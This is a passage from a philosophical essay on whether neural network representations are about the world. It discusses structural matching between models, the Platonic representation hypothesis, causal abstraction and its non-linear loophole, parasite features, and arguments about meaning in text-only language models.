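Whether a match succeeds depends heavily on the search method. On one problem with ten classes, the matching with the lowest score was correct for all ten, but three common search methods got only 19% to 38% of the classes right on average because they stopped at matchings with higher scores. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that two representations differ in structure, unless we know that the search found the matching with the lowest score.

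The team also accurately matched sets of up to about 40 classes, but they had chosen those sets by looking for classes whose distances in the two models agreed best under the true pairing. Such sets therefore exist, but someone without the true pairing couldn't have found them this way. Adding other classes made the matching worse. Schnaus and colleagues also point out that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, hardly appear in photographs, and that symmetries can leave several matchings equally good.

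In a preliminary test, gradually shuffling the correct pairing of images and captions steadily reduced the similarity between the two representations. The same happened in networks with random weights, so some of the shared structure must already be in the images and texts before any training.

### Translating between text models

Search engines and similar programs often store each passage of text as a single vector, called an embedding. Each embedding model has its own coordinates, so one model's vectors are normally useless to another. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program called vec2vec to translate between models without paired examples. It received a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other, all from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers.

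During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and vec2vec learns to make this difficult. Vec2vec also learns to recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between vectors. When the researchers removed any one of these requirements, accuracy in their test case fell from 91% to zero.

A translation counted as correct if the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the same passage embedded by the other model. Three of the five main models descend from the same earlier network, BERT, and their vectors were so alike that they matched correctly 99% to 100% of the time without translation. Models with different ancestors provide better evidence, because their untranslated vectors almost never matched correctly, while vec2vec's translations did 82% to 100% of the time.

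Standard Gromov–Wasserstein matching also failed almost completely for these models, even though it received both models' embeddings of the same 8,192 passages. The problem seems to have been the size of the search, because Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, succeeded by starting with far fewer items. His program works in four steps:

1. It sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters (30 for one pair of models) and finds the centre of each.
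2. It matches the centres using only the similarities among them, and repeats these two steps 30 times to reduce the effect of bad matchings.
3. It describes every passage by its similarity to the matched centres, and uses these descriptions to find rough partners.
4. It fits a rotation to the rough partners, then improves the partners and the rotation in turn.

The program was right 96% to 100% of the time. It used 60,000 passages and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Carnap's procedure for naming the stations on his railway map also began with the biggest junctions.

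Both programs rely on more than distances between the same items. The two sets of passages come from one collection, so the same topics are common or rare in both, and the clusters fall in similar places. When Jha and colleagues applied their trained translators to medical records, accuracy fell to between 1% and 60% for models with different ancestors. Accuracy for translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, ranged from 0% to 72%, even though the test used only texts.

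### Do better models become more alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed a general explanation for such results, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that models become more alike as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the idea behind the hypothesis, that images and texts are both projections of one underlying world. The hypothesis is named after Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

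Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models on pictures paired with text. One of their measures, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the ten items closest to each item in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. Language models that were better at language shared more neighbours with image models. The researchers knew the correct pairs throughout, so the test measures how similar the two structures are, not whether they can be matched without knowing the pairs.

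Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two side effects of size can produce the same trend. Larger models have activations with more dimensions, and some similarity measures rise when there are many dimensions relative to the number of items, even for unrelated data. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are more pairs.

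To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and texts many times and recalculated the best score each time. They took the level that only 5% of these scores exceed as the threshold, and rescaled the real score to

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or 0 if it is below the threshold. They then repeated the original test with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairs of models. For a popular measure that compares the whole table of similarities, the correlation between a language model's ability and its likeness to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near which, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

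*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) agrees about distances but argues that the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The researchers linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of connections, then counted how many connections the two networks shared. After the same correction, this count also rose with model size. But it still depends heavily on local neighbourhoods, because every item's link to its nearest neighbour belongs to the shortest network, and these links make up at least half of it. This helps explain why the new measure had a correlation of 0.97 with mutual nearest neighbours.

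Their results on distances are more informative. They multiplied each shared link by a weight that falls as its two lengths diverge:

exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ),

where D and D′ are the lengths after putting both models on the same scale. A smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost 0 for τ = 0.01. For nearest neighbours, the weighted scores were 86%, 39% and 6% of the unweighted ones, and the tendency for larger models to be more alike faded as the comparison became stricter.

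These figures suggest that the two lengths of a shared link typically differ by about 15%, roughly as much as the sides of our distorted rectangle. That is close enough to match a few well-separated items, such as ten object classes or 20 text clusters, but it can easily lead to mistakes when many items have similar positions. Carnap's railway map avoids this problem because it uses only connections.

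*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed account of the "Platonic object" that models' representations are supposed to converge on.

### A reply to Newman

Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that structural matchings are so easy to find that they can't explain meaning by themselves. Li and colleagues answer that Newman's objection doesn't apply to their brain-scan study because they specify the two relations they compare, which are nearness between words' activations in the language model and nearness between brain responses to words in the scans. They add that these are the same relation, and that Newman himself proposed specifying the relation as a remedy.

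I think they are right that their result is not trivial. They fixed both relations and tested the rotation on words it was not fitted on, so the match could have failed. The unlabelled results are even less trivial, because matching 85 of 93 colours correctly by chance is extremely unlikely.

But Newman's remedy was to name a relation between events in the physical world, such as causal proximity. The nearness in this study is between one activation and another in the language model, and between one pattern of blood flow and another in the brain. The reply therefore defends the claim that the model and the brain have similar structures when they process the same words. A claim that either structure resembles the things the words refer to would need a third relation, between those things.

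Li and colleagues also credit Carnap's *Aufbau* with the idea that structural similarity can give a representation its content if the system makes some use of the relations. Carnap instead required the basic relation to be founded, or natural. A system could make no use of a natural relation, and an unnatural one could be useful to a particular machine.

### Two guidebooks with the same mistake

Suppose two guidebooks list the tram stops as Harbour, Museum, Market and Park, in that order, but Market comes before Museum on the real line. The guidebooks match because both writers copied an older guidebook that swapped the two stops. The match is good evidence that the guidebooks have a common source, but that source need not be the tram line.

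Li and colleagues compared image and language models and argue that, because the two kinds learn from separate data, "the only common source of bias is the world". They limit this claim to image models that learn without labels. But their best results came from ResNet models, which learn to sort photographs into categories that people have named. Of the three types of image model, the one that learned only by filling in missing parts of photographs did worst.

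Even those models learned from photographs that people took and selected. People photograph what interests them, usually in its normal surroundings, and write about the same things. The study also averages all the photographs that people have given the same name, so the boundaries of each visual concept come from language. These choices could make an image model and a language model more alike without making either more accurate about the objects.

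Photographs are nevertheless partly independent of text, because a cat's shape affects the light that reaches a camera whatever anyone has written about cats. If an image model and a text model both place cats nearer to dogs than to aeroplanes, a likely explanation is that cats really are more like dogs, which affects both photographs and texts. Agreement between two text models is much weaker evidence about the world, because both may have learned from the same web pages. A stronger test would compare a text model with measurements that nobody had selected or labelled using words, such as recordings from fixed cameras.

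The colour experiment also shows why we have to specify what a representation should match. GPT-4's ratings matched those of people with typical colour vision almost perfectly, but matched those of people with red-green colour blindness no better than chance. Kawakita and colleagues note that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that GPT-4 presumably learned mostly from English text. The match is strong evidence that GPT-4 had learned how people with typical colour vision in such a region judge colours. It is much weaker evidence about the physical properties of coloured light, since people's own ratings couldn't be matched with the amounts of red, green and blue.

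## Do interventions escape Newman's objection?

Neither probes nor the comparisons in the previous section can show whether a model uses what its activations contain, so researchers turned to interventions. If changing part of an activation changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts, that part seems to have the hypothesized role.

Interventions may only partly escape Newman's objection. Newman could map a structure onto any large enough set because the mapping didn't have to have any effect, whereas intervening on a network has an effect that researchers can't make up. But they still have to choose which part of the activation to change, and the objection can apply to that choice.

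### Swapping a variable between two runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Under this theory, the network carries out the algorithm if each of the algorithm's intermediate variables has a counterpart inside the network, and changing the counterpart always has the same effect on the answer as changing the variable.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, apply the theory to a task with four objects:

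(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. So it is True for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but False for A, B, C, C. One natural algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be A, B, C, C and the source be D, D, E, F.

1. Run the algorithm on the source. The variable "the left pair matches" is True.
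2. Run the algorithm on the base, but put this True in place of the base's own False. The right pair matches too, so the answer changes from False to True.
3. Run the network on both inputs. Copy the supposed counterpart of the variable from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.

The network passes if its answer is now also True. In symbols, the algorithm computes v = f(x) and then y = g(x, v). When the value of v from source s is swapped into base b, the algorithm's answer is g(b, f(s)), and the network must give the same answer for every b and s. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two answers match.

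### Finding the counterpart

The simplest counterpart would be a single neuron or a group of them. Geiger and colleagues show why this can fail with a tiny network that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it answers True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. To test whether h₁ is the counterpart of p, take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. Swapping p should make the answer True. But copying h₁ = 0.60 from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers False.

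The test fails because each neuron mixes p with q. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees in the right direction, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. We can then swap the first coordinate, rotate back, and get the answer True. The rotation is an alignment map. It translates an activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables while the rest are spare. The map must be invertible so that we can turn the edited coordinates back into an activation.

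Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. Researchers leave the network and the algorithm fixed, make many swaps, and adjust the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

Geiger and colleagues used it on a three-layer network that had learned the four-object task perfectly. They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The table gives the accuracy for a network with 16 neurons in each layer and eight coordinates for each variable. Guessing would give about 0.50.

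| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the left pair and the right pair match | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A search through groups of neurons, without rotations, reached only 0.60 for the first algorithm. The network appears to check both pairs in its first layer and to have merged the results by its third.

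A perfect score does not show what the counterpart represents. In a second experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". Swaps of the variable "the first word implies the second" worked every time. But Geiger and colleagues could divide its counterpart into two parts that each held one of the words, with an accuracy of about 97%, so it stored both words rather than the relation between them. Dividing the counterpart this way failed in the four-object network, which suggests that this network does represent whether a pair matches.

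### Every algorithm fits every network

The theory itself doesn't require a rotation. It requires only an invertible map, and Sutter and colleagues proved that this leaves far too much freedom. Without further restrictions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
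3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that the second condition holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce nearly any token in practice.

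The tiny network for "p and q" shows how the proof works. An odd way to compute "p and q" is to check whether p and q are equal, store the result as v, and then answer True if v and q are both true. The network just adds up its inputs, so it has no obvious counterpart of v, but we can still construct one.

1. Number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4. Let the map send their activations to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first coordinate stands for v, since 1 and 4 mean "equal" and 2 and 3 mean "unequal". The second coordinate is spare.
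2. Swap v from the source 00 into the base 01. The result is (1, 2), which no input produces. It records both inputs, so we can look up the algorithm's answer. The source makes v true and the base makes q true, so the answer is True.
3. Let the map translate (1, 2) back into any unused activation for which the network answers True. Do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, using the algorithm's answer for each.

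Every swap now gives the right answer. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. There are always enough labels, because a single coordinate can take more values than there are inputs, and enough activations, because each answer corresponds to a region of them.

A linear map couldn't do this. It would read v from a weighted sum of p and q, and a swap would move the activation along a fixed line, by an amount proportional to the difference between the source's reading and the base's. With 01 as the base, the sources 00 and 11 must change the answer to True, while 01 and 10 must leave it False. So the readings for 00 and 11 would both have to be higher than those for 01 and 10, or both lower. But if the weights are a and b, the first two readings are 0 and a + b, and the other two are b and a. Both pairs have the same total, so neither can lie entirely above the other.

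This closely parallels Newman's argument. He defined a relation by copying a structure, and here we number the activations however we like and define the map by copying the algorithm's answers. In Newman's case, the only thing left to discover was how many things there are. Here, we can discover only that the network has enough distinct activations, enough room for the variables, and the ability to give each answer.

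The network's response to an activation is a real causal fact, but which activation counts as "the base with a different v" depends on the map. We used the same trick in the fever theory, where we made a relation between patients and grains of sand satisfy a law by writing the fever into the relation's definition.

### Can a computer learn these maps?

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find one from a limited number of examples or that the map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, built from invertible neural networks, and scored them on held-out swaps.

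They began with the four-object task. Rotations again did worse in the later layers, as Geiger and colleagues had found. Non-linear maps were almost perfect at all three layers for the first two algorithms in the table, so the two results appeared to merge by the third layer only when the maps were rotations. On a small untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached over 80%.

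The next test used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other person's name. Non-linear maps perfectly aligned this algorithm with randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned it with the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task, though less accurately than with the same models before training.

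A model that can't do a task can still pass an intervention test, because the map is trained on the right answers. The map can learn the task itself, and the model only has to output whichever name the edited activation pushes it toward.

Other results show that these maps are less powerful in practice than in the proof. The algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues looked into this, a non-linear map fitted 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, it couldn't get above 55% even on those same swaps. The map was probably too small to express the complicated function that the proof requires.

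The sentence task has a similar limit. The learned map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed the problem. The probes that memorised a label for each word had a similar weakness, so a held-out test needs to change whatever a map could have memorised.

The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training, so its accuracy doesn't show when the model learned the task. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. But linear maps sometimes did better than the model, so even they may learn part of a task themselves.

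### Joining two unrelated directions

Restricting researchers to linear maps blocks the general proof but still allows some spurious successes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can join two unrelated directions in activation space. One separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output. A swap then uses the difference between the groups to push the activation in the steering direction.

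They illustrate this with an invented rule of grammar, in which a man "is" next to the counter but a woman "are" next to it. A language model that follows normal English grammar could be given one extra neuron, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. No other part of the network receives this value, so the neuron can't affect anything the model writes.

Suppose the model also has a direction for verb number, where values below 0 lead to "is" and values above 0 lead to "are". The value is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", so their activations are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5), with the useless neuron first. Suppose also that the first coordinate of the alignment map runs at 45 degrees to both directions. Swapping that coordinate's value from "the woman" into "the man" moves the activation from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The subject's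 gender appears to control the verb, although the model doesn't use gender to choose it.

Real models don't need an extra neuron, because they already have many directions that separate inputs. Suppose a linear map turns a difference d between two inputs into a push of size kd along the steering direction. Let D be the smallest difference between inputs from different groups, and S the largest between inputs from the same group. Suppose also that a push larger than P always produces the desired answer, and a push smaller than Q never changes the answer. We need kD > P and kS < Q, so k has to lie between P/D and Q/S. Such a number exists whenever

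P/D < Q/S,

which is true if the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each. A rotation can't choose k freely, so it needs the groups to be far apart to begin with. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove versions of the result for both kinds of map.

They then looked for the invented rule in real models. Each of their maps was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. With these maps, they found strong effects of gender on verb number in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps with the best map multiplied the odds of the verb form the rule requires by about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone multiplied these odds by about 13.

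Nobody would believe that a language model follows this rule, so the false result does little harm. The second case is more worrying, because other researchers had proposed it as a plausible account of how a model adds. In 27 + 64, the units add to 11, so we carry a one, while in 18 + 11 there is nothing to carry. If a model has a variable for the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

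Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map in Llama-3.1-8B in which the carrying signal reliably changed the answer by 10. But they could also train maps in which the same signal changed it by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to change a sum by 7, for example. Since the method works for every amount from 1 to 10, its success with 10 is hardly evidence that the model carries.

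Two further checks support this. Removing the two directions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random directions hardly changed it. This is suggestive but not decisive, because a model can sometimes make up for a missing part. In the second check, the researchers moved activations around the plane of the two directions and recorded the answers. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For normal subject-verb agreement in number, by contrast, the two directions lined up, and ordinary sentences already lay in the region for the correct verb. Llama may still have a variable for carrying, perhaps in a non-linear form, but this map gives little reason to think so.

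Testing on new words doesn't remove the problem. In another experiment, the maps used the difference between food and entertainment to control whether Llama called a sentence positive or negative. Swapping "breakfast" into "The concert was impressive and rewarding" was supposed to make "negative" more likely. With nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, such swaps multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37. The maps had joined two real and general features of the model that don't belong together, rather than memorising words.

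### What could justify linear maps?

Carnap tried to rule out arbitrary relations by requiring a founded one, and restricting alignments to linear maps is meant to rule out arbitrary alignments in the same way. Linearity is more precise, since anyone can check whether a map is linear, while Carnap had no test for whether a relation is founded. But like Carnap's requirement, it needs a justification from outside the theory, because the definition of causal abstraction gives no reason to prefer linear maps.

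One justification for linearity comes from how networks are built. As with linear probes, the next layer can easily use information that a linear map can isolate. A map like the one in the proof would require a long calculation that no part of the network performs. Linearity isn't a strict rule, though. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Róbert Csordás and others, which found that recurrent networks, an older kind that reads a sequence one item at a time, store sequences in a non-linear form.

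The training results offer some empirical support. Linear maps fit the 410-million-parameter model well only after it has learned the task, as they should if they reflect something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. The reasoning also risks being circular, because if researchers look only for linear counterparts, finding them doesn't show that models generally store information linearly.

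The non-linear representation dilemma is that researchers may miss variables a network uses if they allow only linear maps, but can find variables it doesn't use if they allow any map. A compromise would be to allow complicated maps and penalise their complexity, as description-length methods do for probes, though researchers haven't agreed how much extra accuracy should justify a more complicated map.

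Parasite features show that linearity is also too weak to replace "founded". The diagonal direction in the grammar example resembles "grue", which joins green and blue using a date. The direction joins gender and verb number using a weighted sum, and it is just as linear as either of them alone. We can reject it only if we know that the model doesn't normally connect the two. Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't define this kind of independence exactly, and for gender and verb number they rely partly on what we already know about English. We have no such knowledge when we don't know how a model does something.

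### In defence of causal abstraction

Some uses of causal abstraction are still worthwhile despite the theorem. A map that memorises activations is an extreme case of overfitting, and it failed the test with new names. Researchers can also compare maps of the same kind across different networks, as Geiger and colleagues did when they introduced their method. On networks with random weights, rotations raised the accuracy above chance only when the networks were far larger than their inputs required. A rotation that works on a trained network of ordinary size is therefore informative, even though an unrestricted map would work on almost any network.

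Finding several algorithms that fit the same network is not always a problem. In a version of the four-object network with 32 neurons per layer, the algorithm that checks both pairs and the one that checks only the left pair each reached 0.99. These results are compatible because a network that checks both pairs also checks the left one. Multiple fits are a problem when the algorithms describe different ways of solving the task, as in the example with p and q.

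Researchers have also disagreed about interventions that change directions later layers ignore. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and others described a case much like the useless neuron and called it an illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and others, including Geiger, replied that a direction the network really uses may overlap with ignored ones, so an intervention isn't wrong just because it changes some of them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept this point, but they object that the map joins two unrelated directions, which can happen even when the model uses both for other purposes.

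A better way to answer Newman is to choose the map before testing its effects. Distributed alignment search trains its map to produce the outputs that count as success, so it is likely to find any pathway that produces them. Nanda and colleagues avoided this when they edited Othello-GPT's board, because they derived the directions from the contents of the board alone. They had specified the relation in advance, as Newman recommended, and the test could have failed.

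This procedure can mislead, since a probe could happen to find a direction that also steers some unrelated output. But in Othello the edits had to change the set of legal moves correctly for squares all over the board, which would take many coincidences to happen by chance. A coincidence is much easier to find for a single variable with two values, such as whether to carry a one, and a training procedure that searches for such a coincidence will often find it.

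## What makes an internal structure about the world and not just about text?

Editing Othello-GPT's internal board showed that the network uses it to predict moves. A language model might also use its internal colour space, even if that space has little to do with colour. People use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words have roughly the same pattern as the colours. Williams points out that the model may have learned only the pattern of the words, and may match the colours only because the words do.

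A photocopied street map is a map of the city because people use it as one, even though the photocopier responds only to ink. The question for language models is whether their internal structures are about anything even when nobody interprets them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this kind of meaning intrinsic and distinguish it from understanding. For example, cells in the visual cortex can represent an edge without understanding what an edge is.

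### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts giving one of the islanders sensible-sounding replies. But it has never seen a coconut, so its skill with the word wouldn't help it pick one out of a pile of objects.

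Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail at unfamiliar requests, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. This reply weakens the prediction, but the octopus still can't tell which objects the word "coconut" refers to.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite a 2024 study in which Shai and others trained transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The geometry of the activations matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each hidden state. Networks can therefore learn something about a hidden process from its visible output.

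However, the octopus's hypothesis would be a kind of Ramsey sentence. It would say that things of one kind grow on things of another kind and that people open them and drink from them, where "grow on", "open" and "drink from" stand for any relations with a certain pattern. By Newman's argument, any large enough collection of things in the sea has some relations with that pattern, so the hypothesis is trivial. The octopus can fix this by adding that the first kind of thing is whatever causes the islanders to send the signal "coconut". It already knows something about causes, since it cut the cable and saw the signals stop. The hypothesis is then no longer trivial, but only because it names a specific relation, causation.

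### Sensitivity and success

Williams adapts an answer from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a structural correspondence can give a state its content only if the system exploits that correspondence. The best-known example is the rat's brain, which has place cells, each most active when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places excite one another. In several proposed accounts of route planning, the brain runs this network while the rat stays still and finds the shortest way to a goal. The plan works because the connections between the cells match the layout of the places.

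A correspondence must meet two conditions to count as exploited. The first is causal sensitivity, meaning that the system's processing must respond to the relations that correspond. Neurons probably differ slightly in colour, and someone could match their shades to objects in the room, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. The second condition is relevance to success. If distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happened to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, the match wouldn't help the frog do anything, even if its brain were sensitive to the distances between the patterns.

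Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. The language models they studied answered questions about capitals by adding a vector to an activation, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Sometimes it only made the right city more likely, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. The models may therefore be sensitive to the relation between the activation for a country and the activation for its capital, although this goes a little beyond what the study tested.

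To judge relevance to success, we have to know the model's task. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation in language models: an activation must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding tests for use by disturbing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at a task the researcher has chosen. Williams objects to letting the researcher choose, because the same activations will seem to be about capitals if we decide that the model's task is to name capitals, and about words if we decide that it is to predict words.

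### If Poland moved its capital

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. People keep writing "the capital of Poland is Warsaw", and a language model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to give the most likely next word.

Williams uses the model's history to choose between these tasks. On Shea's account, an outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped establish the behaviour through natural selection, the individual's survival or learning from feedback. A frog snaps at small, black flying things because such things have usually been flies, so it fails when it catches one that isn't a fly.

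Language models learn from feedback, often in two stages. The first, pre-training, is next-token prediction, which doesn't penalize a likely continuation for being false. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the model. The people may be told to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Williams concludes that "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model that has only been pre-trained, but a failure for one that people have trained to give true answers.

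This doesn't yet show what the model's internal structure is about. A pre-trained model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might first represent the correct capital and then adjust its prediction towards a likely mistake. Or it might rely only on the statistics that link names of countries with names of cities.

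Williams proposes an experiment to separate these possibilities. Researchers would adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely and, separately, to match the word statistics more closely. The two patterns probably differ in places, since texts may mention Australia with Sydney, or Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with the capital. If matching the real capitals improves the model's performance more, the model was probably exploiting that correspondence. Performance should be measured by how likely the text is for a pre-trained model, and by how true the answers are for a model trained to be accurate.

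A 2023 study by Chen and others comes close to this. They pushed activations for city names away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates, and two language models became much worse at naming each city's country. Pushing the activations toward those values helped slightly. But they didn't test for a match with word statistics, and they scored the answers for truth even though both models had only been pre-trained.

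The full experiment would still be hard to interpret. If the activations affect the answers at all, moving "Australia" towards "Canberra" will make the answers more accurate, whatever the model relied on before. The text explanation is also stronger if it includes statistics that take context into account. "Australia" may appear most often with "Sydney", but people usually write "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". These statistics will match the real capitals except where writers are wrong or out of date. Only those cases can separate the two explanations, and there a pre-trained model makes better predictions by following the writers.

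*Representation in large language models* objects to tying representation to success at all. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map is still a map of Toronto. Williams could answer that past success fixes the content, so later misuse doesn't change it. But by that account, a system that had read its internal map backwards from the start would have no map, which is the conclusion the objection was meant to avoid.

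### Causes and history

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that structure can help to give a representation its content, but they think causes and history are essential. On their view, a state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke does about fire, and learning or selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. Certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene when they respond and there is no edge.

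A text-only model seems to fail the first condition, since no coconut has ever directly affected its input. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they heard of it from others, who are connected to uranium by a chain of causes. A language model is connected to the world in the same way, with one more link in the chain.

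These causes can also settle questions that structure leaves open. Four ways of numbering the squares on an Othello board fit every legal game. But if the training games were played on a real board, the label for C5 is in the data because somebody put a disc on C5 rather than on the matching square at the other end of the board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback can meet the second condition because raters who reward truthful answers judge them against the world. In a 2026 post about their paper, they explain that some internal states survive this further training because they carry information that helps the model answer correctly. They suggest more tentatively that predicting moves may be enough in a game like Othello. The best way to predict legal moves is to keep track of the board, so training may give some states the function of tracking it.

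Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar comparison with evolution. Training keeps weight settings that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps useful traits. Weights don't change at random as genes do, but this doesn't affect whether a state has a function. It does matter what the errors are about, and in pre-training they are about text.

On this account, two identical internal maps could be about different things. Suppose a developer copies a pre-trained model and trains one copy to be accurate, changing only its last few layers. Both copies keep the same map of Europe in their middle layers. The map in the accurate copy may now be about cities, because it survived by helping to produce true answers, while the map in the other copy may be only about words. Similarly, a forged banknote isn't real money even if it is physically identical to a real one. But if content depends on history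 in this way, nobody can discover it by examining activations alone. It is also debatable whether training selected a map that it never changed.

### An exception for "and"

Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that structure may be enough for logical words such as "and" and "or". These words don't name anything in the world, so a model that has learned how they relate to other expressions may have learned their whole meaning.

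Even here, the structure has to include more than a table of truth values. Suppose we find a symbol * in an unknown language that combines two values, a and b, like this:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | a | b |
| **b** | b | b |

The table fits two readings equally well. If a means true and b means false, * means "and", because the result is true only when both parts are. If the meanings are swapped, * means "or", because the result is false only when both parts are.

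We can decide between them by looking at how people use sentences. Someone who says "It's cold and wet" is also committed to "It's cold", but someone who says "It's cold or wet" is not. A model can learn this from text because writers mostly assert what they believe. So the exception holds if the structure includes what people assert, but not if it includes only the table.

### Postage stamps and the role of a concept

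Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus argument's assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" means something although no such machine could exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or be a scent that ants leave on their letters. Nobody has thought of all the possible stamps, so the word's meaning can't depend on having encountered them. Something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

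On this view, a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. Similarly, F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Piantadosi and Hill think language models can learn such roles from text because it comes from people who use the concepts, just as someone can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others.

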